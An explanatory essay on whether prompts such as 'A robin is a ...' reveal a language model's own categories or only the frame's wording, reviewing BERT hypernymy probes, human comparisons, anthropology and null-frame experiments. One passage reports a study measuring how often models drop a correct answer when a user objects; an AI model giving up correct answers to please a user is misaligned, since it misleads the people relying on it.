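# Do prompts reveal a language model's own categories, or only the wording of the prompt?

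## What would it mean for a model to have categories of its own?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. It can then continue a sentence, fill in a form or answer a question. Researchers use these abilities to study how the model sorts things into categories (whether it groups robins with birds, for example) and how it describes itself. They give it a text, called a prompt-based probe, and treat the continuation or answer as evidence.

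A model that completes "A robin is a kind of" with "bird" may be applying a category, a grouping that also shapes what it writes about nests, cats and migration. Or it may only have learned that "bird" tends to follow those words. We can't tell which from the completion alone.

### How the probes work

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. After "A robin is a kind of", the token "bird" might get 0.7 and "thrush" 0.1, with the rest spread thinly over thousands of others (the figures are invented). To write a sentence, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the steps:

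P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A researcher who can see these numbers can compare answers that the model never wrote out, such as "bird" and "fish". Otherwise, the researcher has only the drawn answers, which depend partly on chance. *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models* (Köhler and Neuhaus, 2024) gives this randomness as one reason why ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, could answer the same question in two ways.

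A base model has been trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may well continue with another question, as a quiz sheet would. Developers make a chat model by training a base model further, on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its replies, until it reliably answers. That extra training may change what a probe picks up. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, note that human feedback arguably gives a model information that plain text lacks, such as what a speaker is trying to convey. Human feedback also lets developers shape what the model writes about itself.

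Probes come in three families. The oldest is the sentence frame, a fixed wording with a slot for the item under study. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) describes the frame "a [W] is a [V]". The researcher puts "robin" in the first slot and reads the model's prediction for the second. If the model has learned the relation, it should predict a hypernym, a word for a more general kind, such as "bird".

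Cao and colleagues prefer frames to the probing classifier, a small model that researchers train to read a property from a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). Because a classifier has its own parameters, researchers can't be sure whether its success comes from the language model or from the classifier. Frames add no parameters, but their wording can influence the result. One check is to use a null frame, which leaves the slot empty or fills it with something uninformative, to see what the frame produces by itself.

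Questionnaires are the second family. Researchers take a list of statements, often one that psychologists wrote for people, and have the model rate its agreement with each on a fixed scale. They add up the ratings as they would for a human respondent and report a score for a trait such as extraversion. That score may not measure anything like extraversion in a program. The degree to which a test measures the property it is named for is called its construct validity.

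Direct questions are the third, and they take several forms. A metalinguistic question asks the model to judge words or sentences ("Is 'bird' a more general word than 'robin'?"). With a frame, the researcher would instead read the judgment from the probabilities. A question about the model's own traits, states or behaviour elicits a self-report. Researchers can also ask about categories indirectly. Köhler and Neuhaus asked ChatGPT for the difference between a monkey and a hammer, and the reply contrasted a living organism with an inanimate object, though neither term was in the question. They used this approach because, when they asked outright for its most general categories, ChatGPT listed categories from the philosophical literature, which did not always match those in its other answers.

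### Linguistic and conceptual relations

Words have a linguistic relation when they occur together in text, as when one often follows another or both belong to a stock phrase. A conceptual relation is between kinds of thing, and it should still hold when different words are used for them.

A model may link the word "shrimp" to "side", because menus print the two close together, and also to "animal". Suppose we replace "shrimp" with "prawn", the German "Garnele", or a description such as "a small ten-legged creature with long antennae that lives in the sea". Shrimp are animals under every one of these wordings, so a model that has the conceptual relation should still link them to "animal". The link to "side" depends on which words appear together in text, so it ought to disappear when we use the description.

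Other pairs are harder to classify by the sentences they fit. "Hot" and "cold" can fill the same gaps in a sentence, and so can "big" and "large", though the first pair are opposites and the second near-synonyms. Cao and colleagues report that methods which rely on word co-occurrence have trouble telling opposites from synonyms for this reason. They also discuss "table" and "furniture", which fit the frames for two different relations because English speakers can call a table a kind of furniture or a part of furniture. A model that accepts both frames may be following English usage rather than applying categories of its own.

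The hardest pairs to interpret are those where the two relations coincide. Robins are birds, and the words "robin" and "bird" also often appear together in print. A correct completion is then weak evidence that the model has a category, because the linguistic relation alone would be enough to produce it.

An experimenter can study a person's categories without relying on words alone, by putting a shrimp on the table, showing a photograph, or watching what the person does in a kitchen. These methods don't work for a system that has learned only from text. It learned that shrimp are animals from words near other words, so the conceptual relation and the linguistic one have the same origin. Some linguists and philosophers conclude that nobody could learn meaning from the form of text alone; others disagree, or point out that training data contain more than form. Models that also train on images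 get more direct evidence of what words refer to. In practice, researchers have to distinguish conceptual relations from linguistic ones by observing what stays constant when the words change.

Ohmer and colleagues built a measurement on that idea. They start from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who observed in 1892 that "the morning star" and "the evening star" present the same object, the planet Venus, in two ways. Someone who knows this should give the same facts about Venus under either name. Their procedure runs as follows. The researchers record a model's answer rᵢ to each of n questions. They have the same model translate or paraphrase every question, put the new versions to it and record the new answers rᵢ*. Consistency is then

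C = (1/n) Σ f(rᵢ, rᵢ*)

where, in the simplest case, f is 1 if the two answers agree in meaning and 0 if they do not. Because the model does the rewording itself, nobody can put a mismatch down to the researchers' private notion of what counts as a synonym. They could still put it down to bad translation, which the study checks separately.

A model can be consistent without being accurate. In the study's example, a model answers "Marrakesh" in both English and German when the right answer is Rabat. That distinction is useful here because a category can be a model's own and still be mistaken.

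Ohmer and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 across five languages and found many inconsistencies, some on questions that only required it to repeat a simple fact. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. The definition has held up better, but it needs a qualification. A model can easily get a high score if the reworded prompt uses words that appear in the same contexts as the original ones. German menus also list shrimp next to side dishes, so even the link to "side" might survive translation. A rewording is more informative when it refers to the same thing in words that usually appear in different contexts, so describing the thing is a harder test than translating its name.

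### Three hypotheses

Suppose that one frame brings "seafood" for shrimp and another brings "animal". There are at least three ways to explain this.

1. **The probe reads stable categories.** The model groups shrimp with animals and also with seafood, it does both across many situations, and each frame happens to bring out one of the groupings. In that case changing the item should change the answer much more than changing the wording does.
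2. **The probe produces the answer.** A phrase like "is a kind of" favours a small set of general nouns whatever stands in front of it. A null frame should then give much the same output as a full one, and a new frame should shift the answers for all items together.
3. **The model has no categories independent of context.** A recipe brings out a cook's sorting and a textbook a zoologist's. Each may be orderly, yet nothing in the model connects them.

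Even if the wording produced the answer, a better probe might still find categories behind it, but no probe will find them if the model has no categories apart from context. The three possibilities can also hold for different concepts in the same model. For example, "bird" could be stable while "abstract object" depends on the question's wording.

Köhler and Neuhaus argue in principle that a language model has no categories of its own to find. In their account, a model maps a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next token, and small changes to the prompt can yield contradictory sentences. They conclude that the parameters contain no coherent view of the world for a prompt to reveal. They compare the model to a parrot, which can learn to say "There are possible worlds!" without holding any view in metaphysics.

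The first step of that argument is weak, because people also speak one word at a time. The calculation that turns a prompt into probabilities may or may not use stable groupings, and the fact that it ends in a probability doesn't show whether it does. The contradictions are better evidence, though people contradict themselves too.

The same study also reports a "stable core" of categories that ChatGPT used with few exceptions, such as the division between concrete and abstract entities. This fits awkwardly with the study's argument. Köhler and Neuhaus got this core by keeping only the categories that recurred across contexts, so it shows that some of ChatGPT's sorting was stable under the variations they tried, but not how much. They cautiously treat the result as a theory of the texts that ChatGPT produces and make no claim about concepts inside it, which leaves open whether anything inside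 the model accounts for the regularity.

### The same dispute about people

Anthropologists argued over a similar question decades before language models existed. In the mid-1950s a group of them, several at Yale, modeled their work on structural linguistics. Linguists do not force an unknown language into the categories of Latin grammar, and these anthropologists thought that nobody should force a people's plants or relatives into a Western observer's categories either. One of them, Charles Frake, argued in *The ethnographic study of cognitive systems* (1962) that an investigator's ready-made categories hide what a culture contains. He illustrated the mistake with the way fieldworkers collect names. The fieldworker holds up an object, the local person says "mbubu", and the fieldworker, who would have said "rock", writes down "mbubu means rock". Frake pointed out that this assumes the world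 is already divided into the same things for everybody.

The remedy was to ask people how they divided it, using questions such as "Is X a kind of Y?" and "How many kinds of Y are there?" Fieldworkers arranged the answers in a tree, called a folk taxonomy, with broad kinds at the top and narrow ones beneath.

The anthropologist Robbins Burling raised an early doubt about this style of work in 1964. He examined a related method, componential analysis, which takes a set of terms (typically kinship words) and looks for distinctions that separate each from all the others. He pointed out that there are many ways to do this for one set of terms. For example, two yes-or-no distinctions are enough to tell four terms apart if each divides the four into pairs. There are three ways to divide four terms into pairs, and any two of these will do, so three different analyses fit the same four words equally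 well. The number of possible analyses grows quickly with more terms. Burling therefore questioned the claim that one particular analysis is "cognitive", meaning that it describes what speakers have in mind. The same worry applies to a model's answers, since more than one system of categories can fit them.

Taxonomic trees depend on the assumption that if X is a kind of Y, and Y is a kind of Z, then X is a kind of Z. In *How tall is a taxonomic tree?*, Randall (1976) thought this assumption gave a false picture of memory. According to *Ethnobiology, Cognition and the Structure of Prehension* (Ellen 1986), Randall held that the trees result from classifying, and that people do not store what they know in that form.

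Ellen, who had studied how the Nuaulu of eastern Indonesia classify animals, took the criticism further. He wrote that question-and-answer frames "to a large extent determine the outcome", which is the second hypothesis applied to villagers instead of a model. People rarely ask one another whether X is a kind of Y unless a visitor introduces the question. Sorting cards into successive piles will always yield a hierarchy, because the instructions contain one, and asking for a definition removes the vagueness with which people ordinarily use a word. In his own fieldwork, he relied increasingly on listening to people talk about animals.

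Frake himself had moved some way in that direction. *A Conversation on Cognitive Anthropology with Charles O. Frake* (Cole, Dore and colleagues, 2015) reproduces a 1977 discussion in which he remarked that it is unusual in life for one person to do nothing but extract information from another. He also said that he had never strongly believed in a "cognitive map" that the right questions would draw out of people's heads. But he did not dismiss the whole enterprise as an artefact. Colour had once been the textbook example of a domain that every culture divides as it likes, until careful research across many languages found regularities in it. Kinship systems also turned out to share dimensions. A method that only reproduced the assumptions built into it would have been unlikely to produce such unexpected results.

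The Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition (1978), a group of psychologists and anthropologists, argued in *Cognition as a Residual Category in Anthropology* that interviews about likenesses and differences are weak evidence of how people think. On this account, psychologists cannot observe thinking directly either, so they vary a task in small, known ways and infer the thought process from the differences in what people do.

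The article's best example is about Micronesian navigators. Thomas Gladwin had interviewed them, made a few short voyages and looked at their results on some tests, and he concluded that they worked by rote within a closed system of local knowledge. David Lewis then sailed long distances with such navigators, far off their usual courses, and they worked out where they were and how to get home by studying the stars and the waves. Gladwin's interviews had not revealed this ability, which the navigators showed as soon as their situation changed.

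### Four tests of "own"

Much of this carries over to language models, and it suggests what a researcher should check before calling a category the model's own.

The first requirement is stability under rewording. The model's answer should stay the same when a synonym, a translation or a description replaces the word, and when the question is framed differently. If the answer changes, the fault could lie with either the probe or the model. If it stays the same, that is evidence against the idea that one particular wording produced it, but the context still could have, since a dozen paraphrases of a zoology question are all about zoology.

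A stronger check is agreement across tasks. If a model puts an item in a category when it completes a frame, it should do the same when it sorts a list, answers a yes-or-no question or explains a difference. Köhler and Neuhaus found that ChatGPT 3.5 failed this check within a single session. It gave national flags as an example of something both physical and abstract, but when asked which of the two a national flag is, it answered that a flag is physical and not abstract. Critics disagree about how much such failures prove, and some hold that models have no stable conceptual core.

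The category should also affect the model's other behaviour. A model that groups shrimp with animals should leave them out of a menu for a guest who eats no animals, even if nobody has asked it to classify anything. This corresponds to sailing in the navigators' case. But the researcher's choice of behaviour matters, as a story Frake told in 1977 shows. Two villages in the Italian Alps had opposite inheritance rules. One left the land to a single son, and the other divided it among all the children. Farming conditions made both rules unworkable, and by Frake's account, which he admitted was a little exaggerated, each village broke its own rule about half the time. Anyone who looked only at how land was passed on would have seen no difference between the villages, but the villagers differed in what they regarded as proper and what they felt they had to excuse. Similarly, a category could shape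 how a model explains or judges something without affecting the choice it makes.

A self-description must also be specific to the model that gives it. This requirement doesn't apply to "shrimp are animals", which any well-trained model should accept. But a model's statement that it would stand by a correct answer under pressure is a claim about that model, and it could be a general impression of AI assistants put in the first person. Researchers can check this with a generic-subject control, which asks the model the same question about AI systems in general. People have a similar weakness. The 1978 article cites work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose subjects explained their own decisions using general theories of cause and effect rather than accurate recall.

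Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran this control on models from six developers. They measured how often each model did something in a range of situations, for instance how often it dropped a correct answer in each subject when a user objected. Then they had the model predict those rates and computed the correlation r between prediction and behaviour, which is 1 for a perfect match in pattern and 0 for none. From a bare description of the situation, models predicted their own behaviour at r = +0.04. With the exact test questions in front of them they reached +0.24, but the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" gave +0.28. The improvement therefore came from seeing the questions, and the word "you" added nothing. How much this counts against self-knowledge depends on the behaviour. Where all models act alike, a general answer is also the right one. On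 several of the behaviours they measured, though, the models differed widely, so an accurate self-report would have had to be specific to the model.

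## What do sentence frames such as "A robin is a ..." recover?

Sentence frames began as search patterns. In 1992 the computer scientist Marti Hearst proposed finding related words in large collections of text by looking for phrases such as "Y such as X". From "birds such as robins", a program can record that "bird" is a hypernym of "robin" and that "robin" is a hyponym (a word for a narrower kind) of "bird". By 2019 researchers were giving language models phrases like these with one word left out. A model always produces an answer, even when a search would find nothing because nobody wrote the phrase, so the researcher has to work out what the answer means.

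Most of the early experiments used BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its developers trained it to restore words hidden in sentences, so it fills a gap using the words on both sides instead of continuing a text. Such models are called masked language models.

The researcher chooses a noun with an undisputed hypernym, such as "daisy", and puts it in the frame "A daisy is a ...". The researcher then ranks the words that could fill the gap by the probability the model gives them, and compares the ranking with a list of accepted hypernyms. The larger of two versions of BERT gave "daisy", "rose", "flower", "berry" and "tree", in that order, which is correct if the first five answers count but not if only the first does.

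The accepted answers often come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy from specific to general. Others come from category norms, which psychologists collect by asking people to name as many birds or tools as they can.

### Negation and plurals

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested BERT with 18 nouns and nine categories from a 1983 experiment on people. The right category was always among BERT's top five answers. It came first for 39% of the nouns in the smaller version of BERT and 44% in the larger. When it didn't come first, BERT's top answer repeated the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy", which is true but uninformative.

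Ettinger then added "not" to the frames. Thousands of words can truthfully complete "A robin is not a ...", so Ettinger compared the probabilities of two words, "bird" and "tree", instead of scoring the first answer. For every noun, BERT gave the higher probability to the true completion without "not" and to the false completion with it. The larger version's first five answers to "A robin is not a ..." were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

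So BERT had linked "robin" to "bird", but it predicted "bird" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". This looks much more like a relation between words than one between concepts.

I would not call that conclusive, because people do something similar for a fraction of a second. The 1983 experiment measured an electrical response in the brain, about 400 milliseconds after a word, that reflects how well the word fits its context. "Bird" fitted "A robin is not a ..." better than "tree" did, even though "bird" makes the sentence false. Writers also tend to deny things that somebody might otherwise believe, so "A whale is not a fish" is a more sensible thing to write than "A whale is not a tree". It is therefore reasonable for a program that predicts text to predict a related word after "not".

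Ettinger's supplementary sentences support this explanation. In negated sentences that somebody might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ...", the larger BERT gave the true word a higher probability every time. In less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ...", it never did. Ettinger suspected that the natural statements were more common in the training data. There were only 16 supplementary items, so these rates are rough.

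*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) uses both negated frames and misprimed ones, which have a misleading word before the frame, as in "Talk? Birds can ...". A person who knows what birds can do would ignore "Talk?". *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) cites that work among the evidence that models' apparent knowledge is sensitive to particular words in the prompt.

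Changing the singular to the plural is a gentler test, because anyone who knows that a robin is a bird also knows that robins are birds. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, first expanded Ettinger's 18 nouns to 576, all with a single sense in WordNet. With this change alone, BERT's first answer was right for only 23% of nouns, and the right answer was among its first five for only 49%. Its perfect score on the original set had depended on a handful of familiar nouns.

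They then limited the possible answers to the nine category names and gave BERT each noun in the singular and the plural. BERT chose the correct category for 68% of nouns in the singular, 44% in the plural, and 37% in both. It completed "A car is a ..." with "vehicle" but "Cars are ..." with "trees".

The study's most telling comparison is with word2vec, an older program that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers learned from the words around it. Ravichander and colleagues used no sentence frame for word2vec, and simply took the category name whose numbers were closest to the noun's. This was right for 61% of nouns in the singular, 55% in the plural and 44% in both. Word2vec therefore came close to BERT in the singular and was more consistent across the two forms, although it only measures how similar the contexts of two words are. If that is enough to get "bird" from "robin", then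 BERT's giving the same answer is weak evidence that it has learned more than which words appear in similar contexts.

However, BERT did use the frame. When the researchers removed "is a" and left only the noun and a gap, accuracy in the singular fell from 68% to 31%. They also hid the noun in 186 sentences from Wikipedia, as in "Through use of an ..., the surgeon creates tiny fractures". BERT picked the right category for 74% of them, so it could evidently recognise a place in a sentence where a tool belongs.

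Some of the plural failures may also come from the frame. English writers usually put an adjective or a verb form after "Cars are", so all nine category nouns are improbable there, and their ranking may depend almost entirely on how common each one is. BERT's first choice was "fish" for both aircraft and bedbugs, which suggests that the frame favoured "fish" regardless of the subject. A null frame could test this.

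### Which frame works best?

A different frame may bring out knowledge that one frame hides. Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, raised this objection to the earlier studies, which had used only very simple frames. They tested a range of frames on the smaller BERT, using 863 everyday nouns from 25 categories. The table shows how often the model's first answer was right under three scoring methods. The strictest accepts only the category name in the norms. A milder one ignores answers that repeat the noun. The mildest also accepts any more general term in WordNet, such as "plant" for an oak. The nouns in the frames are only examples.

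| Frame | Category name only | Repetitions ignored | Any WordNet hypernym, repetitions ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A robin is a ..." | 30.3% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| "A robin is a type of ..." | 16.2% | 31.4% | 43.0% |
| "My favorite ... is a robin" | 35.7% | 35.7% | 50.8% |
| "a ..., such as a robin" | 48.3% | 50.3% | 57.6% |
| "A robin is a .... So is a sparrow." | 51.7% | 57.4% | 61.5% |

Hearst's pattern did better than any other frame with a single noun. Adding a second noun did better still, partly because it clarifies ambiguous nouns. "Orange" could be a fruit or a color, but beside "purple" it can only be a color. The second noun also helped the model because Hanna and Mareček took it from the same category as the first. When they had a program choose a similar word instead, the score under the middle method fell from 57% to 47%.

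The frame "is a type of" states the relation more clearly than "is a", but surprisingly it did only about half as well under the strictest scoring. Hanna and Mareček suggest that this is because the phrase is less common in the training data. The gap between the two frames shrinks as the scoring becomes more lenient, from 14 points to 7 and then to under 4. Most of the apparent failure came from repeated nouns and from answers that were true but not the expected ones. But some answers were wrong, such as "wine", "coffee" and "grape" for "mauve", which may be mauve but are not kinds of color.

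A year later, "is a type of" came out on top. Jain and Espinosa Anke (2022), in *Distilling Hypernymy Relations from Language Models*, were working on taxonomy induction, where a program receives a list of terms from one field and has to arrange them in a hierarchy. They did it zero-shot, meaning that the model got no examples of correct links to learn from. They scored the result by

F = 2PR / (P + R)

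where P is the share of proposed links that are correct and R is the share of correct links that the program found. The table gives the average F, as a percentage, over lists of terms about the environment, science, food and equipment, along with the number of times each phrase occurs in BERT's training text.

| Phrase | Occurrences | Average F |
|---|---|---|
| "is a type of" | 14,503 | 25.5 |
| "is the type of" | 809 | 24.2 |
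| "is a kind of" | 2,934 | 23.6 |
| "is a form of" | 9,518 | 22.1 |
| "is one form of" | 124 | 17.9 |
| "is a" | 9,328,426 | 7.4 |
| "is a type" | 15,085 | 1.0 |

These counts are evidence against the idea that rarity makes a frame perform worse. "Is a" is more than 600 times as common as "is a type of" and did far worse. Jain and Espinosa Anke argue that a frame must first be grammatically complete and express hypernymy unambiguously, and that frequency matters only among frames that meet both conditions. "Is a" fails because many words that aren't hypernyms can follow it, as in "trout is a delicacy". The last row shows that grammar matters. "Is a type" is at least as common as "is a type of", since the longer phrase contains it, but without "of" it is nearly useless. Even among frames that meet both conditions, frequency explains little. "Is the type of" occurs 809 times and beat "is a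 form of", which occurs 9,518 times.

The order may have reversed because the studies differed in several ways. Hanna and Mareček used everyday nouns with short, familiar category names, and "A hammer is a tool" is an ordinary English sentence. Jain and Espinosa Anke used specialised terms and scored links in a hierarchy. In one of their methods, the model could choose only among listed terms, which ruled out answers like "thing". Any of these differences could favor one frame over the other, and neither study varied them one at a time.

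The best frame also depends on the model. Cao and colleagues tested seven hypernym frames on six models. Both versions of BERT did best with "is a subordinate type of", a phrase people rarely write. The larger version of RoBERTa, a masked model built on BERT's design, did best with "is a type of". Of two sizes of Llama-3, a 2024 model from Meta that continues text, one did best with "is a" and the other with "is a kind of". A frame that works well on one model may therefore understate what another has learned.

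### One animal in many frames

Percentages hide what the wrong answers look like. Gao and Langlais (2023), in *RaTE*, give a good set of them. They wanted to grade hierarchies of restaurant terms that other programs had built, using a language model as the judge. A link from "seafood" down to "shrimp" counts as correct if "seafood" is among the model's first ten answers in at least one of their frames. They list the first five answers for shrimp in eleven frames, and seven of these are below. The answers fall into three main groups:

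- **Collocations** are words that often go with "shrimp", or with the frame itself, in stock phrases.
- **Grammatical fillers** complete the sentence and say next to nothing about shrimp.
- **True hypernyms** name a more general kind.

| Frame | Collocation | Grammatical filler | True hypernym | Neither | Rank of "seafood" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "shrimp is a ..." | joke, must, winner, favorite, hit | | | | 959 |
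| "shrimp is a kind of ..." | joke, treat, disappointment | thing | dish | | 146 |
| "shrimp is a type of ..." | | thing | dish, food, seafood | sauce | 5 |
| "... such as shrimp" | sides | | food, seafood | fish, shrimp | 3 |
| "A ... such as shrimp" | side | lot, variety, combination | protein | | 40 |
| "An ... such as shrimp" | order | item, option | ingredient, animal | | 197 |
| "My favorite ... is shrimp" | roll | thing, part, item | dish | | 16 |

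The sorting involves some judgment. "Dish" applies to shrimp on a plate but not to shrimp in the sea, and "protein" is both a menu heading and a kind of food.

The prompt "A ... such as shrimp" produces "lot", "variety" and "side", while "seafood" ranks 40th. Without the "A", "seafood" rises to third, and with "An" it falls to 197th. The model has the same information about shrimp in all three cases, so a low rank doesn't show that this information is missing. The ranks differ because of English grammar. "A seafood such as shrimp" is awkward and "an seafood" is wrong, so a good predictor of text should rank the word low in both. "Animal" ranks in the top five only after "An", the one article that suits it.

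"Shrimp is a ..." fails for a different reason. Its completions, "joke", "must", "winner" and "hit", are words people use in restaurant reviews, and Gao and Langlais trained several of their models further on Yelp reviews. They note that models tend to produce expressions that are frequent in their training samples. The frame also allows opinions like these. They fit less easily after "is a type of", and with that wording "seafood" rises from 959th to fifth.

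The ranking can also be informative when the first answer is wrong. Given "... is a type of", a large version of BERT wrongly ranked "fish" first for both mussel and clam, but it ranked "seafood" third for both and first for lobster. It ranked "seafood" only 57th for beef and 73rd for chicken. The frame was the same each time, so it can't have produced the difference by itself. BERT had learned something that separates shellfish from meat, though we can't tell from this whether it had learned more than which words tend to occur together.

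Pooling the frames worked reasonably well for Gao and Langlais's purpose. They scored seven hierarchies, and the resulting order matched a manual ranking except that third and fourth place were swapped. The first author alone made the manual ranking, and found some of the hierarchies difficult to order.

### People and models on six relations

It is hard to know whether 48% is a poor score without knowing how people do on the same frames. People might say "pet" or "friend" when the answer key says "animal". Cao and colleagues supplied this comparison, and they extended it to six relations:

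- hypernymy, from "robin" to "bird"
- hyponymy, from "bird" to "robin"
- holonymy, from a part to its whole ("a wall is a part of a ...")
- meronymy, from a whole to its part ("a building has a ...")
- antonymy, between opposites
- synonymy, between words with nearly the same meaning

They wrote 40 frames and filled them with nouns to make 10,507 probes. They recruited 48 people online, and four of them answered each probe with up to five nouns. They tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and Llama-3. To avoid the trouble with articles, they ran a probe once with "a" and once with "an" where the gap needed an article, then combined the results according to how common each article is in English.

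Their basic measure, soundness, is the share of first answers that are on the accepted list, averaged over nouns and frames:

S = (1 / (|W| × |P|)) × Σ h(w, p)

Here |W| is the number of nouns, |P| is the number of frames for the relation, and h(w, p) is 1 if the first answer for noun w in frame p is on the list and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every noun-frame pair. For people, the first answer is the one they gave most often.

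People scored 0.90 on opposites and between 0.54 and 0.75 on the other relations. On most relations, their first answer was outside the list for at least a quarter of the probes, but that doesn't mean they don't know what a robin is. The best model scored 0.57 on opposites, and the best model scores on the other relations were typically around 0.30.

People completed "an answer is similar to a ..." with "response", "reply" and "solution", but all six models ranked "question" ahead of every accepted synonym. Cao and colleagues found that the masked models in particular often produced opposites, whatever relation the frame named. They suggest that this happens because opposites often appear together in text, as in "day or night". BERT's "A robin is not a bird" is the same type of mistake, because a strong association between two words outweighs the rest of the sentence.

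Results also depended on direction. Llama-3 did better than the masked models at going from "robin" to "bird", but the larger RoBERTa did best at going from "bird" to "robin", although it is more than 20 times smaller than the smaller Llama. If a model stored the fact that robins are birds independently of wording, we would expect it to use that fact in both directions. But the frames for the two directions were not exact reversals of each other (one was "my favorite bird is a ..."), so the frames may explain some of the gap.

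I think the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The people had instructions to answer with single nouns, while the models had only the frame, and Llama-3 sometimes ranked words like "in" or "but" near the top. A few bad frames can also lower a model's average score. With "the word ... has an opposite meaning of the word ...", the smaller Llama scored 0.86 on opposites, close to the human average and far above its own average of 0.57.

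Even with its best frame, no model reached the human average on hypernymy. The highest score was 0.47. People also seem to cope better with odd wording. In a preliminary test, Cao and colleagues found that the spread of hypernymy scores differed from frame to frame in all six models, but they found no good evidence of this in people. These results are from 2024, and developers have released several generations of models since Llama-3.

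### What a completion can establish

A correct completion shows that the model has learned some connection between "robin" and "bird". The evidence is better if "bird" ranks lower when the noun is "hammer", but the connection may still be only linguistic, given how well word2vec did. Hanna and Mareček point out that in the study by Ravichander and colleagues, BERT failed more often on nouns that were uncommon or had never appeared with their hypernym in Wikipedia. We would expect this if many of the correct answers came from phrases in the training text. However, Cao and colleagues found little correlation between how common a word is and how well models did on it.

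A failure is harder to interpret, because it can have many causes other than a missing connection between the two words. The article before the gap may rule out the right word. The model may repeat the noun, or give a true answer that isn't on the list. The frame may be one that usually introduces something else, such as an opinion. The model may also be unable to produce the right word in a single gap. BERT's standard vocabulary, for example, splits "appetizer" into three pieces, so the word can't fill a gap meant for one piece. Researchers should at least try frames that avoid these problems before saying that a model lacks the connection.

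Trying many frames, however, creates the opposite risk. With eleven frames and ten answers from each, a word has 110 chances to appear, and a word like "food" will appear for nearly anything a restaurant serves. To check for this, researchers can measure how often wrong hypernyms appear among the answers to the same frames.

Misra and colleagues avoid gaps altogether. They compare two whole sentences that differ in one noun, such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly", and count the model as correct if

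log p(can fly | A robin) > log p(can fly | A penguin)

This test doesn't require one-word answers or a complete list of accepted answers. It also checks whether a model uses categories to infer properties, since a model that groups robins with birds should treat them as having the properties of birds. Misra and colleagues tried 49,280 such pairs on 22 models of the time. The models did well when the nouns were very different, as with a lion and tea for "is a mammal", but accuracy fell by as much as 25 points when the nouns were similar.

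The researchers then used an invented animal, as in "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly", so that the model could not rely on a phrase it had seen before. Models mostly seemed to manage this. But when the researchers inserted "A dax is a penguin" between the two sentences and compared "a wug can fly" with "a dax can fly", the larger models that continue text did worse than chance. Apparently, they had been assigning the property to the last animal mentioned.

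## How much of an answer does the frame supply by itself?

All the frames described so far had a word in the slot. In 2023, while studying how a language model stores spelling, Matthew Watkins began using null frames, which have no real word there.

Before a model can calculate with a token, it replaces the token with an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, uses 4,096 numbers per embedding, so each of its 50,257 tokens is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Watkins calls the average of these points the centroid. Nearly all the tokens lie about 1 unit from it, and most of the space holds no tokens.

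In *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins (2023) shifted the embeddings of ordinary words and had GPT-J define the result. As he moved "hatred" away from its original position, the definition changed from a strong feeling of dislike to "a person who is not a member of a particular group". The definitions of other words changed similarly. He then put random points into the frame "A typical definition of '...' would be", choosing 100 points at each of 112 distances from the centroid. None of the points matched a word, but GPT-J defined them all, and a few themes recurred across the definitions.

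| Distance from the centroid | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| About 1, where the tokens lie | members of groups, power over others, states of being |
| 2 to 200 | small, round, flat or sharp things, holes, religious groups, royalty |
| Over 500 | members of a group with something in common |

Watkins wrote that he had no idea what this meant, but he suggested that it looked like a primitive ontology (a scheme of the most general kinds of thing) arranged in layers around the centroid. If so, a prompt would have revealed categories that belong to the model rather than to any particular word.

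Some of the layering comes from ordinary geometry. Readers pointed out that random points in thousands of dimensions nearly all lie at about the same distance from any given point, and Watkins added this to his post. The geometry doesn't explain why the definitions change with distance.

In a follow-up, *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024), Watkins moved the embedding of "broccoli" along a straight line from the centroid. At distances between about 0.53 and 145, GPT-J defined it as some kind of vegetable or plant. Just below that range, GPT-J defined it as "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family", and closer to the centroid, as a person who is not a member of a group. Just above the range, the definition was again a member of a group. A recognisable word therefore overrides the frame over a wide range of distances, and the frame's usual answer returns once the embedding no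 longer identifies the word.

### An empty slot

Random embeddings are unusual inputs, so a model might respond to them in unusual ways. A colleague of Watkins ran a simpler test, giving the base version of GPT-4 the frame with nothing between the quotation marks. The model completed it with "a person who is not a member of the clergy", one of the most common definitions that GPT-J had given for random embeddings.

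Watkins (2024), in *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, extended the work to sixteen base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Nine of them produced the clergy definition, word for word, for some random point. He also lists thirteen of the models' definitions for the empty string, all of which describe a person who is or is not a member of something. OpenLLaMA 3b described a member of "a group or organization", and two of the Pythia models described somebody outside the Mormon church. Watkins had expected GPT-4 to define emptiness, silence or absence, but never saw it do so.

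The wording of the frame affected the completions. The table shows some of GPT-4's completions at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most probable token.

| Frame, with nothing in the slot | Completion |
|---|---|
| A typical definition of "" would be | a person who is not a member of the clergy |
| According to the dictionary, "" means | a person who is not a member of the clergy |
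| Webster's Dictionary defines "" as follows | a person who is not a member of the clergy |
| According to Webster's Dictionary, "" means | to make a hole in the ground by digging |
| According to my dictionary, "" means | to make a hole in something |

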